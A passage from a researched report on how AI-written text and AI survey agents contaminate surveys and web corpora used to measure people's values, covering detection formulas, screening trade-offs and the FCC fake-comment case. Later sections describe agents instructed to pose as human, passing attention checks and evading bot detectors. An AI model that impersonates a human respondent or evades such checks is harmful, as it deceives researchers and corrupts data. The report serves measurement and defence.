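|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific | Weekly ChatGPT users who ever had help from it | 68% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific | Workers who report ever using AI | 11% to 14% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific | Submissions with any content from ChatGPT | 1% |
| Asher and colleagues | Prolific | People who submitted text they did not type | 9% |
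| Xu and Malkin | Prolific | People suspected of using AI for a written answer | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk | People suspected of using AI for a written answer | 84% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Prolific | People who failed any of five AI tests | 6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Five other sources | People who failed any of five AI tests | 9% to 20% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mechanical Turk | People who failed any of five AI tests | 41% |
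| Gordon and colleagues | All except Mechanical Turk | Responses from automated browsers | 1% or less |
| Gordon and colleagues | Mechanical Turk | Responses from automated browsers | 11% to 16% |

The unit accounts for the difference between 68% and 1%, since both come from the same people. The task probably accounts for much of the difference between 1% and 9%. But the platform also matters. With the same task and method, Xu and Malkin's rate was ten times higher on Mechanical Turk, and Zhang and colleagues' was nearly seven times higher. Mechanical Turk closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). The most alarming rates therefore come from a platform that researchers can no longer use, though its workers may have moved to others.

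These figures could soon be out of date. The chat histories end in February 2026, and Gordon told Retraction Watch in the spring that he wouldn't feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* also warns that nobody has independently tested the platforms' defences against determined attackers.

A reasonable range for the AI part of ε is 0.5% to 3% for a short opinion survey with fixed answers on a vetted panel. A vetted panel checks its members' identities and follows their record over time. The lower end is roughly the rate at which ChatGPT supplied subjective content on Prolific. The upper end allows 2% for help from all chatbots and another 1% for autonomous accounts. About 1% is a sensible central value. For questions that ask people to write, the share could approach 10%.

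The range for an open marketplace, where respondents come from many suppliers or sign up with few checks, is much wider, at about 1% to 18%. The lower figure assumes that automated browsers are the only AI present. The upper figure is the corrected failure rate for Qualtrics, the highest among the sources that still operate. That rate is based on only 102 people, and some of those who failed were probably humans pasting text. Neither range includes bogus human respondents, who may well outnumber the AI in an open marketplace.

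## Reading values from web text that is partly written by AI

To estimate a value distribution from found text, researchers must choose documents, attribute them to authors, classify the value or stance each one expresses, and add up the results. All four steps can go wrong even when none of the text is written by AI.

Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, followed most of this chain on Reddit, where discussion communities are called subreddits. They collected posts and comments from January to August 2022 and dropped those with fewer than ten words or fewer than ten upvotes (approving votes). They also dropped text that was not in English and small communities, which left 11,616 subreddits, and took a random 1,000 items from each large one.

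One language model then estimated whether a post touched on each of ten values defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition, security and self-direction. A second model classified the post as for or against the value. The second step matters because a community can talk a lot about a value it rejects. Posts in the atheism subreddit, for example, often concerned tradition but were negative about it on balance.

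The classifiers were far from perfect. The stance model scored 0.72 out of 1 against labels that two people had agreed on after discussion. The two had agreed only moderately before the discussion, so some of the error comes from the task itself, since readers often disagree about which values a post expresses.

Borenstein and colleagues averaged the scores over the posts in each subreddit without first grouping posts by author, so people who posted more counted more. Averaging suited their aim, which was to study communities rather than populations. But it does not give a distribution of values, and they acknowledge that a single set of averages hides the values of the individuals in a community.

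Borenstein and colleagues also compared their results with surveys. Across American states, the prominence of tradition in a state's subreddit correlated at 0.55 with how conservative its residents were and at 0.63 with how religious they were. Across 32 countries and all ten values, the average correlation with survey results was −0.03, which is essentially none. This failure can't be due to AI-written text, because all the text predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They suggest that Reddit's users differ from survey respondents, and that people react to each other online in ways they don't when filling in a questionnaire.

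### Counting documents instead of people

Suppose a community has 100 members. Ten of them post 20 times each, and the other 90 post once. Eight of the ten frequent posters favour a proposal, as do 36 of the other 90. The proposal then has support from 44% of the members but 68% of the posts, even though everyone is sincere. A filter that requires ten upvotes could add to the distortion. It is meant to remove low-quality text, but it probably removes minority views too, because a post that most of the community dislikes will seldom get that many upvotes.

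Copied text can distort the count much more. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. These rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery (Arbel, 2021). The New York Attorney General later found that 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake (Axios, *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments*, 2021).

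The fake comments came from both sides. A broadband industry group spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments supporting repeal. Its contractors were supposed to recruit supporters with prizes such as gift cards, but instead made up comments and attached real people's names without their consent. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. On the other side, a 19-year-old student used software to submit 7.7 million comments under false names, and an unknown source submitted another 1.6 million.

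On these figures, 9.3 million fake comments supported the rules and 8.5 million opposed them. A simple count would therefore have shown a divided public, with between 42% and 61% supporting the rules, even if the genuine commenters had all agreed with each other.

Removing duplicates would not have solved the problem. Pew Research Center found that seven texts made up 38% of all submissions, and that 57% of the comments came with temporary or duplicate email addresses. It also found that on at least five occasions, more than 24,000 identical comments arrived within one second. Only 6% of the comments were unique, according to The Hill's *FCC net neutrality comments rife with fake users, duplicate messages*. But if the other 94% were copies and about 82% of all comments were fake, the Attorney General did not count at least two million of the copies as fake. Many of these probably came from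 real people who had signed a form letter. Keeping one copy of each text would discard nearly all of their comments, and counting one comment per name would still include the industry campaign's forgeries.

In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 American agencies between 2016 and 2026. By their count, about 25 million of these concerned the 2017 repeal. They grouped near-identical comments and analysed one from each group. This works well for mapping the arguments people make, which was their purpose, but it gives a letter that a million people signed the same weight as a letter from one person.

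### Comments that AI may have written

Faking the FCC comments did not require a language model. Schneier (2021) observed that investigators had caught the scheme because it was relatively crude, and warned that AI would make it possible to produce convincing comments in bulk. A model can word every comment differently, so a search for duplicates would miss them.

A case in California may be an early example. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air pollution authority rejected a proposal to phase out gas-powered appliances. The vote was 7–5, according to Planning Magazine. The board had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the plan. A Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted by Government Technology, traced the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". A public affairs consultant with industry ties had hired the company,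 according to Canary Media. State lawmakers asked for an investigation in March 2026 (CleanTechnica, 2026).

It remains unclear what the AI did. If it drafted messages that residents read and chose to send, the comments are submitted views, although the campaign decided whom to ask. If it sent messages in the names of people who knew nothing about them, the case resembles the FCC fraud. Investigators can't tell which happened from the wording of the comments, so they would have to contact the supposed senders. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (August 2026) described a wider pattern of "seemingly fake public feedback" against renewable energy in several American communities, though such feedback need not come from AI.

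Official totals can mislead even when nobody writes fake comments. The form on the federal government's comment website used to ask how many people a submission represented, and any number up to 999,999 was added to the public total. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) reports that the press credited a proposal on federal grants with 500,000 comments when the true count was about 164,000. The government removed the question in September 2026. Agencies have less reason than researchers to worry about inflated totals. The law focuses on the substance of the arguments and does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive (Marcum and Paine, 2026, *How Many Comments is a Lot?*).

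### Measuring the AI share by classifying documents

Before correcting for AI text, a researcher needs to know how much of it there is. Let α be the share of a corpus that AI wrote or substantially rewrote. This share differs from ε because AI-written text can still express the view of the person who published it.

The simplest method is to run a detector, a program that scores how likely a text is to be AI-written, and count the documents it flags. Detectors miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human text, so the flagged share has two parts:

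flagged share = sensitivity × α + false-positive rate × (1 − α)

Sensitivity is the share of AI documents that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of human documents that it flags by mistake. Solving for α gives

α = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

If a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 90% flags 35% of documents, the true share of AI-written documents is (0.35 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01), or about 38%. The earlier correction to Zhang and colleagues' failure rates used the same formula with a sensitivity of 100%.

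The false-positive rate is fairly easy to measure, because almost everything published before ChatGPT was written by people. Sensitivity is harder to measure, since nobody has a large sample of ordinary web pages whose authors truthfully recorded how they used AI. If the sensitivity in the example were 70% instead of 90%, the answer would be 49%.

Researchers usually estimate sensitivity by generating AI text themselves. For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the digital marketing agency Graphite had GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each write 2,000 articles. Three commercial detectors missed between 0.07% and 2% of them on average. But Graphite did not test AI drafts that a person had edited. Detectors also have difficulty with paraphrased text, translated text and unfamiliar kinds of writing, according to *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026). Sensitivity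 on the web is therefore probably lower than these tests suggest.

The choice of threshold can also determine the result. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) treats comments below the 30th percentile of a "human probability" score as AI-assisted. This cutoff can help researchers compare two kinds of comment, but it can't measure α because it labels about 30% of comments as AI-assisted regardless of how many actually are.

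### Measuring it from word frequencies

The second method estimates α for the whole corpus without classifying any single document. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, developed it to study peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess each other's papers. It has four steps:

1. Collect human reviews from before ChatGPT, and have a language model write reviews of the same papers from the same instructions.
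2. Count how often each adjective appears in the sentences of each collection.
3. Mix human and AI text in known proportions, and check that the method recovers those proportions.
4. Find the value of α that makes the words in the new reviews most probable.

For the last step, let H(x) be the probability of the adjectives in sentence x if a human wrote it, and A(x) the probability if AI did. The estimate is the α that maximises

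Σ log[(1 − α)H(x) + αA(x)]

where the sum runs over all the sentences.

An invented example with a single word shows why this works. Suppose that "commendable" appears in 0.1% of human sentences, 5% of AI sentences and 0.6% of the sentences in a new corpus. Then α is (0.6 − 0.1) ÷ (5 − 0.1), or about 10%. This is the detector formula with the word as a very weak detector. The full method combines evidence from many such words.

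In tests on mixtures with known shares of AI text, the estimates were within 1.8 percentage points of the true share for reviews from the same conference and 2.4 points for reviews from others. The best competing detector had errors of up to 6.2 and 11.2 points, respectively. Liang and colleagues then estimated that AI had substantially modified 10.6% of the sentences in reviews for one large AI conference in 2024, compared with an estimate of 1.6% the year before. At another conference, their estimate was 16.9%. They found no significant rise at the Nature family of journals.

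The method assumes that people still choose words as they did before ChatGPT. If reviewers have picked up "meticulous" from reading chatbots' prose, the method will count some sentences they wrote themselves as AI text. It also assumes that the researcher's AI samples resemble the text people get from chatbots, which depends on the models and prompts those people use. The formula for H and A treats the words in a sentence as independent, which is false, but the tests suggest that this does little harm in peer reviews.

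Differences between groups of writers can cause larger errors. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, applied a similar method to journal abstracts from 2021, when the true share of AI-written text should have been close to zero. With one benchmark for all authors, the average estimate was 4.4%. It was 17% both in economics and management and in the arts, humanities and education, but below 1% in mathematics and physics. Estimates were also higher for the United States than for Russia. Separate benchmarks for each combination of country and field reduced the standard deviation across groups from 5.2 to 1.6 points, but the average stayed at 4% to 5%.

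A study of values could run into the same problem. If members of one community write in a style that resembles a chatbot's, using the same benchmark for every community will make much of their text look AI-generated. A researcher who then discards the suspicious text will underrepresent that community's views.

### How much of the web AI writes

Published estimates of the share of web text written with AI range from about 1% to 50%, depending on which documents the researchers count. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from a July 2026 snapshot by Common Crawl, a public web archive. They used a detector that scores each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and found that 10% of the pages scored at least 0.2, their threshold for showing signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing.

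Many of those pages were older than ChatGPT. Among pages with a publication date after its release, the figure was 35%. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and Pew Research Center cautions that they are not a random subset. The overall figure was 10%, and the detector wrongly flags about 1% of older pages, so 35% could apply to all new pages only if about a quarter of the July sample was published after ChatGPT's release. If the share was larger, new pages without dates must contain less AI text than new pages with dates. This seems plausible, because news sites and blogs are more likely to date their pages than shops or clubs are.

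In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) dated each page by when the Internet Archive first saved it, so they didn't need publication dates. They ran a detector on the longest paragraph of each English page, provided it had at least 100 words. By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35% of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

Graphite counted only articles, including listicles. It found that the share of new ones written mainly by AI rose to 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and has stayed near 50% since early 2025.

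| Study | Documents counted | What counts as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All pages in a July 2026 sample | A score of 0.2 or more | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated pages published since ChatGPT | A score of 0.2 or more | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New sites, mid-2025 | AI-generated or AI-assisted | About 35% |
| Graphite | New articles and listicles, early 2026 | Mostly AI text | About 50% |

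Graphite has the highest figure even though it counts an article as AI-written only if AI text makes up most of it, so its definition can't explain the gap. The difference probably comes from the type of page. Companies publish cheap articles to attract visitors from search engines, and AI makes these articles even cheaper to produce. Graphite's other research suggests that the AI-written ones mostly don't appear in Google's results, so AI's share of what people read may be much smaller than its share of what is published.

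In the 2026 samples, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages, and about 1% of pages belonging to American universities (.edu) and government bodies (.gov). The government figure comes from only about five pages out of 669, and the same detector flagged 0.2% to 0.4% of government pages before ChatGPT existed, so the true share could be close to zero.

None of these figures can stand in for α in a collection of forum posts. Common Crawl contains little from sites that require a login or payment, and Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) notes that some paywalled publishers block it, which may lead researchers to undercount human writing. A researcher studying a forum would have to measure the AI share there, which is difficult because many posts are too short for detectors to classify reliably.

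Detectors are also better at estimating how many pages are AI-written than at identifying which ones. Pew Research Center's two detectors produced similar totals and agreed on 96% of pages, but most of that agreement was on pages that both classified as human-written. The Center's statistics imply that when one detector flagged a page, the other flagged it only about 60% of the time. Researchers who deleted every flagged page would therefore remove somewhat different pages depending on the detector they used.

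### Why the AI share does not reveal human values

Suppose that AI wrote 35% of the documents about euthanasia in a corpus, and that 60% of all the documents favour legalising it. A researcher who knows only α cannot apply the bias formula, because it requires ε and Q.

The contamination share may be far below 35%, because AI-written text can express a person's own view. Liang and colleagues reduced human reviews to outlines and had a model expand the outlines into full reviews. Their method counted these as AI text, although the judgements had come from human reviewers. Light proofreading by ChatGPT barely changed the estimate. The AI paragraphs in Röttger and colleagues' experiment also defended opinions that the participants already held. If all the AI documents about euthanasia were like this, they would be valid submitted views, and the 60% support figure would need no correction. If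 none of them expressed anybody's view, genuine support could be from 38% to 92%.

Q depends on what people ask the models to write. Spangher and colleagues had several models comment on proposed federal rules, and only 5.1% of the models' claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30.4% of human claims. If such models supplied 35% of the claims, measured opposition would fall from 30.4% to about 21.5%. But a campaign against a rule would ask for objections, and if every AI claim opposed the rule, the same 35% share would raise measured opposition to about 55%.

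AI's share of a whole corpus may differ greatly from its share of the text that expresses values, since most text expresses none. Spangher and colleagues found that 26.6% of human claims made a normative argument (one about what is right or fair), compared with 4.5% of GPT-5-mini's. If that model supplied 35% of all claims, it would supply only about 8% of the normative ones. On a subject where normative arguments are more common in AI text than in human text, the share would be higher than 35%. A researcher therefore needs to measure α among the documents relevant to the question, which may be too few for a precise estimate.

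AI text can also cause software to misclassify values. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI pages had an average positive-sentiment score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for other pages. A classifier that relies on tone might label positive text as approval. The AI pages were also 33% more similar to each other in meaning, as one would expect if AI narrows the range of views on the web. But the comparison did not control for subject, so both differences could arise if AI pages are more often advertisements. The study found no significant evidence that AI text had made the web less accurate or less varied in style.

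### Repairs and what they lose

Using only text from before late 2022 removes almost all chatbot output. The safest way is to use an archive copy made before then, because a copy from 2021 can't contain later text, whatever date the page displays. This also avoids discarding the large majority of pages that have no date. But old text can't show what people think now, including about issues that have arisen since. The cutoff also doesn't remove earlier contamination, such as the fake comments submitted to the FCC, or make the writers representative.

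A researcher who needs recent text can divide the corpus into strata by type of site, measure α in each, and rely on those where it is low. This could exclude most of the target population. Government and university sites are likely to have low α, but their pages mostly present the positions of institutions. Ordinary people argue about right and wrong on forums and in comment sections, many of them on .com sites. Dividing a forum into its communities would be more useful, provided that each community has its own benchmark for human writing. The researcher could then check whether the estimated values change when the communities with the most AI text are left out, though a change might reflect either AI text or a real difference between the communities.

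Giving each verified author one vote is the only one of these repairs that counts people instead of documents. In the earlier community of 100 members, it would lower measured support from 68% to the correct 44%. It also prevents mass copying from distorting the result, as long as verification establishes that the named person sent the text.

Verifying writers' identities is expensive, and many people write about sensitive subjects only if they can do so anonymously. Requiring proof of identity would exclude them, and their views may differ from those of people who are willing to sign their names. It would also exclude most existing text, because researchers can't trace who wrote it. The remaining text would at best show the distribution of views that people post, so researchers would still need a survey to learn what people who don't post think.

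## Screening out and verifying respondents

Researchers who suspect contamination usually begin with screening, which means removing individual respondents who appear not to be genuine. Every check misses some contaminated responses and removes some genuine people. If it catches a share s of the contaminated responses and wrongly removes a share f of the genuine people, the contamination share among those who remain is

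ε(1 − s) ÷ [ε(1 − s) + (1 − ε)(1 − f)]

The numerator counts the contaminated responses that pass, and the denominator counts all responses that pass. If 10% of a sample is contaminated, and a check removes 80% of the contaminated responses and 10% of the genuine ones, then 2 contaminated and 81 genuine responses remain out of every 100. The contamination share falls to 2.4%, but 9 of the 17 deleted responses came from genuine people. The share falls only if s is larger than f, so a check that removes genuine responses at a higher rate than contaminated ones raises it.

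A check that removes some genuine respondents does little harm if their views are similar to those of the people who remain. But suppose half the public holds a view, and the check removes 20% of the people who hold it and 10% of everyone else. Of 100 genuine respondents, 40 who hold the view and 45 who don't would remain, so the view's share would fall from 50% to 47%.

Screening can introduce more error than it removes. Suppose the same example has 10% contamination and the check catches 80% of it. If 80% of the contaminated answers express the view, the estimate is 53% before screening and 48% afterwards, so an error of 3 points becomes an error of 2 points in the other direction. If 60% of them express it, the estimate falls from 51% to 47%, and screening more than doubles the error.

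Some groups report more AI help with writing than others. Stanford Graduate School of Business notes that newcomers to Prolific are one such group. Deleting everyone who had this help will therefore remove a larger share of these groups. Deleting only the affected answers would keep these respondents' other answers.

### Three methods on one sample

In most surveys, researchers don't know which respondents are genuine, so they can't measure s or f directly. Mercer instead applied three screening methods to one opt-in sample and compared the quality of the data that remained after each. The sample was 11,114 American adults surveyed in November 2024, shortly after the presidential election.

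The simplest method was to ask trap questions about things that almost nobody could truthfully claim. Besides the question about the International Space Station, Mercer asked about an invented social media platform, payments from a railway agency that closed in 1920, and service on a class of icebreaker with only two ships. Mercer flagged the 18% who claimed at least one of these.

The second method was Sentry, a commercial prescreening system from CloudResearch. It asks a few questions before the survey begins and inspects the respondent's device, location and browser. Nearly half of the sample failed at least one check. Of these, 70% had given a problematic written answer and 47% had said "yes" too readily, but only 7% had failed a check for fraudulent behaviour. Sentry would normally have turned these people away, but Mercer let them continue in order to compare their answers with the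 others'.

For voter-file matching, Mercer asked respondents for their name and home address and looked for them in a commercial list of nearly all registered voters. Only 49% agreed to give their details, and the list contained 73% of those who did. This method therefore discarded 64% of the sample.

Mercer weighted each remaining group to the same population totals before comparing them.

| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
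|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| The same, ages 18 to 29 | 10% | 2% or less | 4% | 25% |
| Average order effect | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Problematic written answers | 12% | 7% | 5% | About 12% |
| Lead for Kamala Harris | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

An order effect is the change in the share of respondents who choose an answer when it moves from the top of the list to the bottom. In the unscreened sample, 43% chose the answer that undocumented immigrants should not be allowed to stay legally when it was listed first, and 34% chose it when it was listed second. Attentive people with settled views should choose an answer at nearly the same rate in either order.

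Trap questions and prescreening improved all three measures of quality. The fall in "yes" answers slightly overstates the improvement, because trap questions are meant to catch people who say "yes" and Sentry, the prescreening tool, tests for the same habit. Sentry also includes a written question, which gives it an advantage on written answers. Order effects are a fairer comparison. The two methods reduced them about equally well, although prescreening removed more than two and a half times as many people. Many of the extra people it removed were probably no worse than those it kept.

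Matching made the data worse because the people who refused to give their details were the more honest ones. Among those who refused, only 3% said "yes" ten or more times, compared with 12% of those who agreed, and the order effect on the immigration question was only 2 points. Asking for a name and address therefore removed the better respondents before any matching took place. The matching then achieved little, since the share with ten or more "yes" answers was still 12% among those it kept. Some bogus respondents evidently gave a real voter's details, though perhaps not their own.

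We can roughly estimate s and f from the published percentages by treating everyone who said "yes" ten or more times as a contaminator. Matching removed about 40% of the contaminators and about two thirds of everyone else. Trap questions removed nearly 90% of the contaminators and about 13% of everyone else, and some of that 13% were presumably bogus too.

### Why the vote estimate got worse

Before screening, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were level at 48% each, which was correct for Harris and two points too low for Trump. Every screening method put Harris ahead, which moved the estimate further from the result. According to Mercer, two errors had been cancelling out. Genuine people in this opt-in sample leaned towards Harris more than the electorate did, while bogus respondents tended to say they had voted for Trump. Those who answered "yes" ten or more times favoured Trump by 30 points.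 Removing bogus respondents exposed the genuine respondents' lean towards Harris.

The bogus respondents probably chose the Republican because he had won. In an earlier Pew study, opt-in respondents with the same habit claimed to have voted for Joe Biden, the winner in 2020, by margins of 34 to 51 points. A correction based on how bogus respondents answered after one election could shift estimates in the wrong direction after the next.

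Mercer's explanation fits trap questions and prescreening better than it fits matching. Matching left a higher proportion of people who said "yes" to everything, which should have helped Trump. Its shift towards Harris may have come mostly from losing genuine Trump voters who didn't want to give their address or were missing from the list for some other reason. A pollster who judged the three methods by the election result would have concluded that not screening was best.

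### Checks that language models pass

Only 1% of the written answers in Mercer's survey were recognisably AI-generated, so the results mainly show how the three methods perform on human respondents. Some of the same checks are less effective against language models. Westwood's agent passed nearly all its attention checks, and trap questions like Mercer's would not have caught it either. Fluent written answers are no longer good evidence that a respondent is careful.

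*Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) reports how several common checks performed in the trial Prolific used to validate its own detector. The trial included 125 people, all with very high approval ratings, and five AI agents. The last two columns of the table apply the results to a hypothetical sample of 1,000 respondents, of whom 10 are agents, matching the 1% upper limit found earlier for most platforms.

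| Check | Agents caught | People flagged | Agents removed, of 10 | People removed, of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% | 3 | 139 |
| Consistency between paired questions | 30% | 15% | 3 | 149 |
| Questions that people shouldn't be able to answer | 47% | 31% | 5 | 307 |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% | 10 | 287 |
| Mouse movements | 94% | 4% | 9 | 40 |
| reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% | 10 | 69 |

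reCAPTCHA is a Google service that scores how likely a visitor is to be human. The illusions caught every agent, but they would have removed about 29 people for each agent. Even mouse tracking, the most accurate check in the table, would have removed four people for every agent. When agents are rare, a low false-alarm rate matters more than catching the last few agents. Some of the people who failed attention checks were inattentive, and a researcher might want to exclude them anyway.

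The mouse-tracking result may not carry over to other surveys. Gordon says the thresholds probably need calibrating for each survey, and people who answer on a phone have no mouse to track.

A later test with more agents produced less encouraging results. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) ran nine agent set-ups through a survey 40 times each and compared them with 3,242 people on Prolific. Every set-up failed at least one check, but no check reliably caught all nine. Some checks caught one agent on every run and another on none. The reCAPTCHA score, which caught 96% of agents in Gordon's test, caught only about a third of these runs, partly because the cut-off was more lenient.

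Rilla and colleagues found that written answers separated agents from people better than timing, clicks or ratings did. They measured the distance between the average agent and the average person. A large distance shows that the groups differ, but not how many individuals a check based on written answers would misclassify.

The same experiment weakens the argument that agents cost too much to be worth using. Three set-ups ran on the researchers' own computer and cost only electricity, while the others cost from 4 cents to $1.81 per survey. These figures leave out the price of the computer and the time to set it up, so they don't prove that anyone could make a profit. The agents also weren't tuned to avoid detection, and several used models that are now well behind the best available.

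Rilla and colleagues recommend combining several checks because different agents fail different ones. Researchers must still decide how to combine them. Suppose again that 10% of the sample is contaminated, and that two checks with independent errors each catch 80% of contaminators and remove 10% of genuine people.

| Rule for removing a respondent | Contamination left | Genuine people lost |
|---|---|---|
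| Fails the one check used | 2.4% | 10% |
| Fails either of two checks | 0.5% | 19% |
| Fails both checks | 3.9% | 1% |

Removing only respondents who fail both checks leaves slightly more contamination than using a single check, but it keeps almost every genuine person. This rule seems better for values research when the people a check wrongly removes might hold distinctive views. In practice, the two checks' errors are likely to be correlated, because an agent built to evade one check may also evade the other, so combining them will help less than it would if the errors were independent.

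### Typing and written answers

Several newer checks record how a respondent produces an answer. The tool described in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* counts keystrokes and flags people who paste text or type far too little for the length of their answer.

Asher and colleagues caught 9% of respondents this way. These respondents outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so screening for poor performance would not have removed them. They were also more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant and answered related questions less consistently, which supports the view that many were not answering for themselves. But Asher and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate in their summary of the tests.

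Typing can also expose autonomous agents. *FP-Agent* (2026) compared several browsing agents with people and found that typing was among the most informative kinds of behaviour. Some agents filled a text box in one step, and others typed much faster than a person could. The agents differed so much that a rule written for one might miss another.

Prolific's check for AI-written answers combines more than 15 signals, including pasting text and switching browser tabs. Gordon reports that it wrongly flagged 0.6% of genuine answers in the company's tests, and that 98.7% of the answers it flagged were AI-written. The 98.7% figure depends on how common AI use is. If 1% of 1,000 answers came from AI, the check would flag about 6 genuine answers and at most 10 AI ones, so at least a third of its flags would be wrong. If 9% came from AI and the check caught them all, only about 6% of its flags would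 be wrong.

Reading the answers is not a reliable way to screen out AI text. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, students familiar with computer science correctly identified whether a person or an AI had written a text about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If they were equally accurate on human and AI text, about three quarters of the answers they flagged as AI in a sample with 9% AI text would be human-written. Automatic detectors work better on longer text, but demanding long answers could discourage people and favour the highly literate, according to the same study.

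Researchers may detect AI use better by looking at all of a respondent's answers together. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) built a test dataset from three real surveys, with answers revised by AI, answers written entirely by AI, and surveys completed by agents with personas. AI use showed up in patterns across a respondent's answers as well as in single answers.

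Preventing AI use avoids the need to decide whom to remove. Prolific cites research in which clearly asking respondents not to use AI, and explaining why, reduced its use from 10.9% to 7.1%. Blocking copy and paste and showing the source text as an image together nearly halved AI use. But *A Penny for Your Prompts* found that disabling copy and paste lowered data quality on Mechanical Turk. Respondents who wanted to avoid effort may have put less into the answers they had to type.

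Xu and Malkin also tried their survey on commercial agents, which often admitted to being AI and declined to take surveys meant for people. The agents in Rilla and colleagues' test had instructions to identify as human, and they rarely admitted to being AI. Asking respondents whether they are AI therefore works mainly against operators who have made no effort to hide their use of agents.

### Motion, devices and history

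Other checks test whether a respondent is human without looking at the survey answers. Bleeker and Gotsch (2025), in *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)*, hide a number in a short video of random black and white dots. The number has the same texture as its background but moves differently. People see it as soon as the video plays, because human vision groups things that move together. Any single frame shows only random dots, so software that examines frames one at a time does not find the number.

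Of 182 managers recruited through Prolific, 181 entered the right number, taking about 11 seconds on average. All 27 students who took the test in a supervised session also passed. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed every attempt, even after the researchers explained how the test worked. The human results suggest a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%, though with 182 people it could be as high as 3%. The AI results are weaker evidence because they come from only two 2025 models and one hidden number. Bleeker and Gotsch acknowledge that a specialised program might solve the test.

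People who can't see the video well would fail, and Bleeker and Gotsch advise warning people with photosensitive epilepsy. Passing shows only that a person was present for those few seconds. That person could still ask a chatbot for the next answer or click through the rest of the survey at random.

Device and account records help with a different problem, one person posing as many. *Is Crowdsourcing a Puppet Show?* (2025) examined two studies on Mechanical Turk and judged that 33% of the accounts in one and 56.4% in the other were probably "puppets", meaning that one person controlled several of them by hand. Shared internet addresses or devices can reveal such accounts, but members of one household or students on one campus network can share them too, so a match is safer as a reason to investigate than as grounds for deletion.

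A platform that follows its members over time can also compare their answers between surveys. If someone reports being 24 in March and 41 in June, at least one of those ages is false. This check works well against people who change their age or ethnicity to qualify for surveys, but it is less useful against an agent that keeps a record of its persona.

A worker's history across surveys is especially useful when a few accounts make most of the AI-assisted submissions. In the data of Sehgal and colleagues, 5% of workers made 64% of them. A worker who uses AI in one survey out of 20 will usually show no sign of it in any single study, but over 50 surveys the chance of at least one assisted submission rises to 92%.

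False alarms accumulate too. At a false-alarm rate of 0.6% per survey, about a quarter of honest workers would have at least one flag after 50 surveys, but only about 4% would have two or more. A platform should wait for repeated flags before it expels anyone. Even then, it may wrongly expel people whose unusual typing or equipment triggers the same check every time.

### Tools that outsiders cannot examine

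Companies that sell survey data report the best detection rates. CloudResearch and Prolific each tested their own detection tools, choosing both the agents and the test. CloudResearch used more than 500 surveys completed by agents and more than 500 by people, and reports catching every agent with a false-alarm rate below 1%. Prolific's check for autonomous agents made no errors in the company's trial.

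Prolific doesn't publish every signal and threshold, because that could help people evade the check. The concern is reasonable, but it leaves researchers relying on the company's word, which was Westwood's objection in Retraction Watch. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, from another company that does bot detection, is unusually open about its limits. Outsiders can't rerun its tests, and it didn't measure how often the systems flagged real people. Without a false-alarm rate, a detection rate is almost useless, because a system that flagged everyone would catch every agent.

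According to Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, the guarantee covers only agents that the company's own check detects. Prolific therefore pays out nothing when an agent passes the check, and nobody can tell from the number of payouts how many agents got through.

An independent trial could measure both error rates without making the methods public. CloudResearch's *The Bot Olympics* announced one in 2026, with a $50,000 prize for anyone whose agent escapes detection. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is due to mix 500 verified people with 500 agents and publish the detection and false-alarm rates. The company expected the first results within weeks of its May webinars, but none appear to have been published by early December. It plans to repeat the contest every three months, which could also show how quickly a good result goes out of date.

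### Deciding who can join

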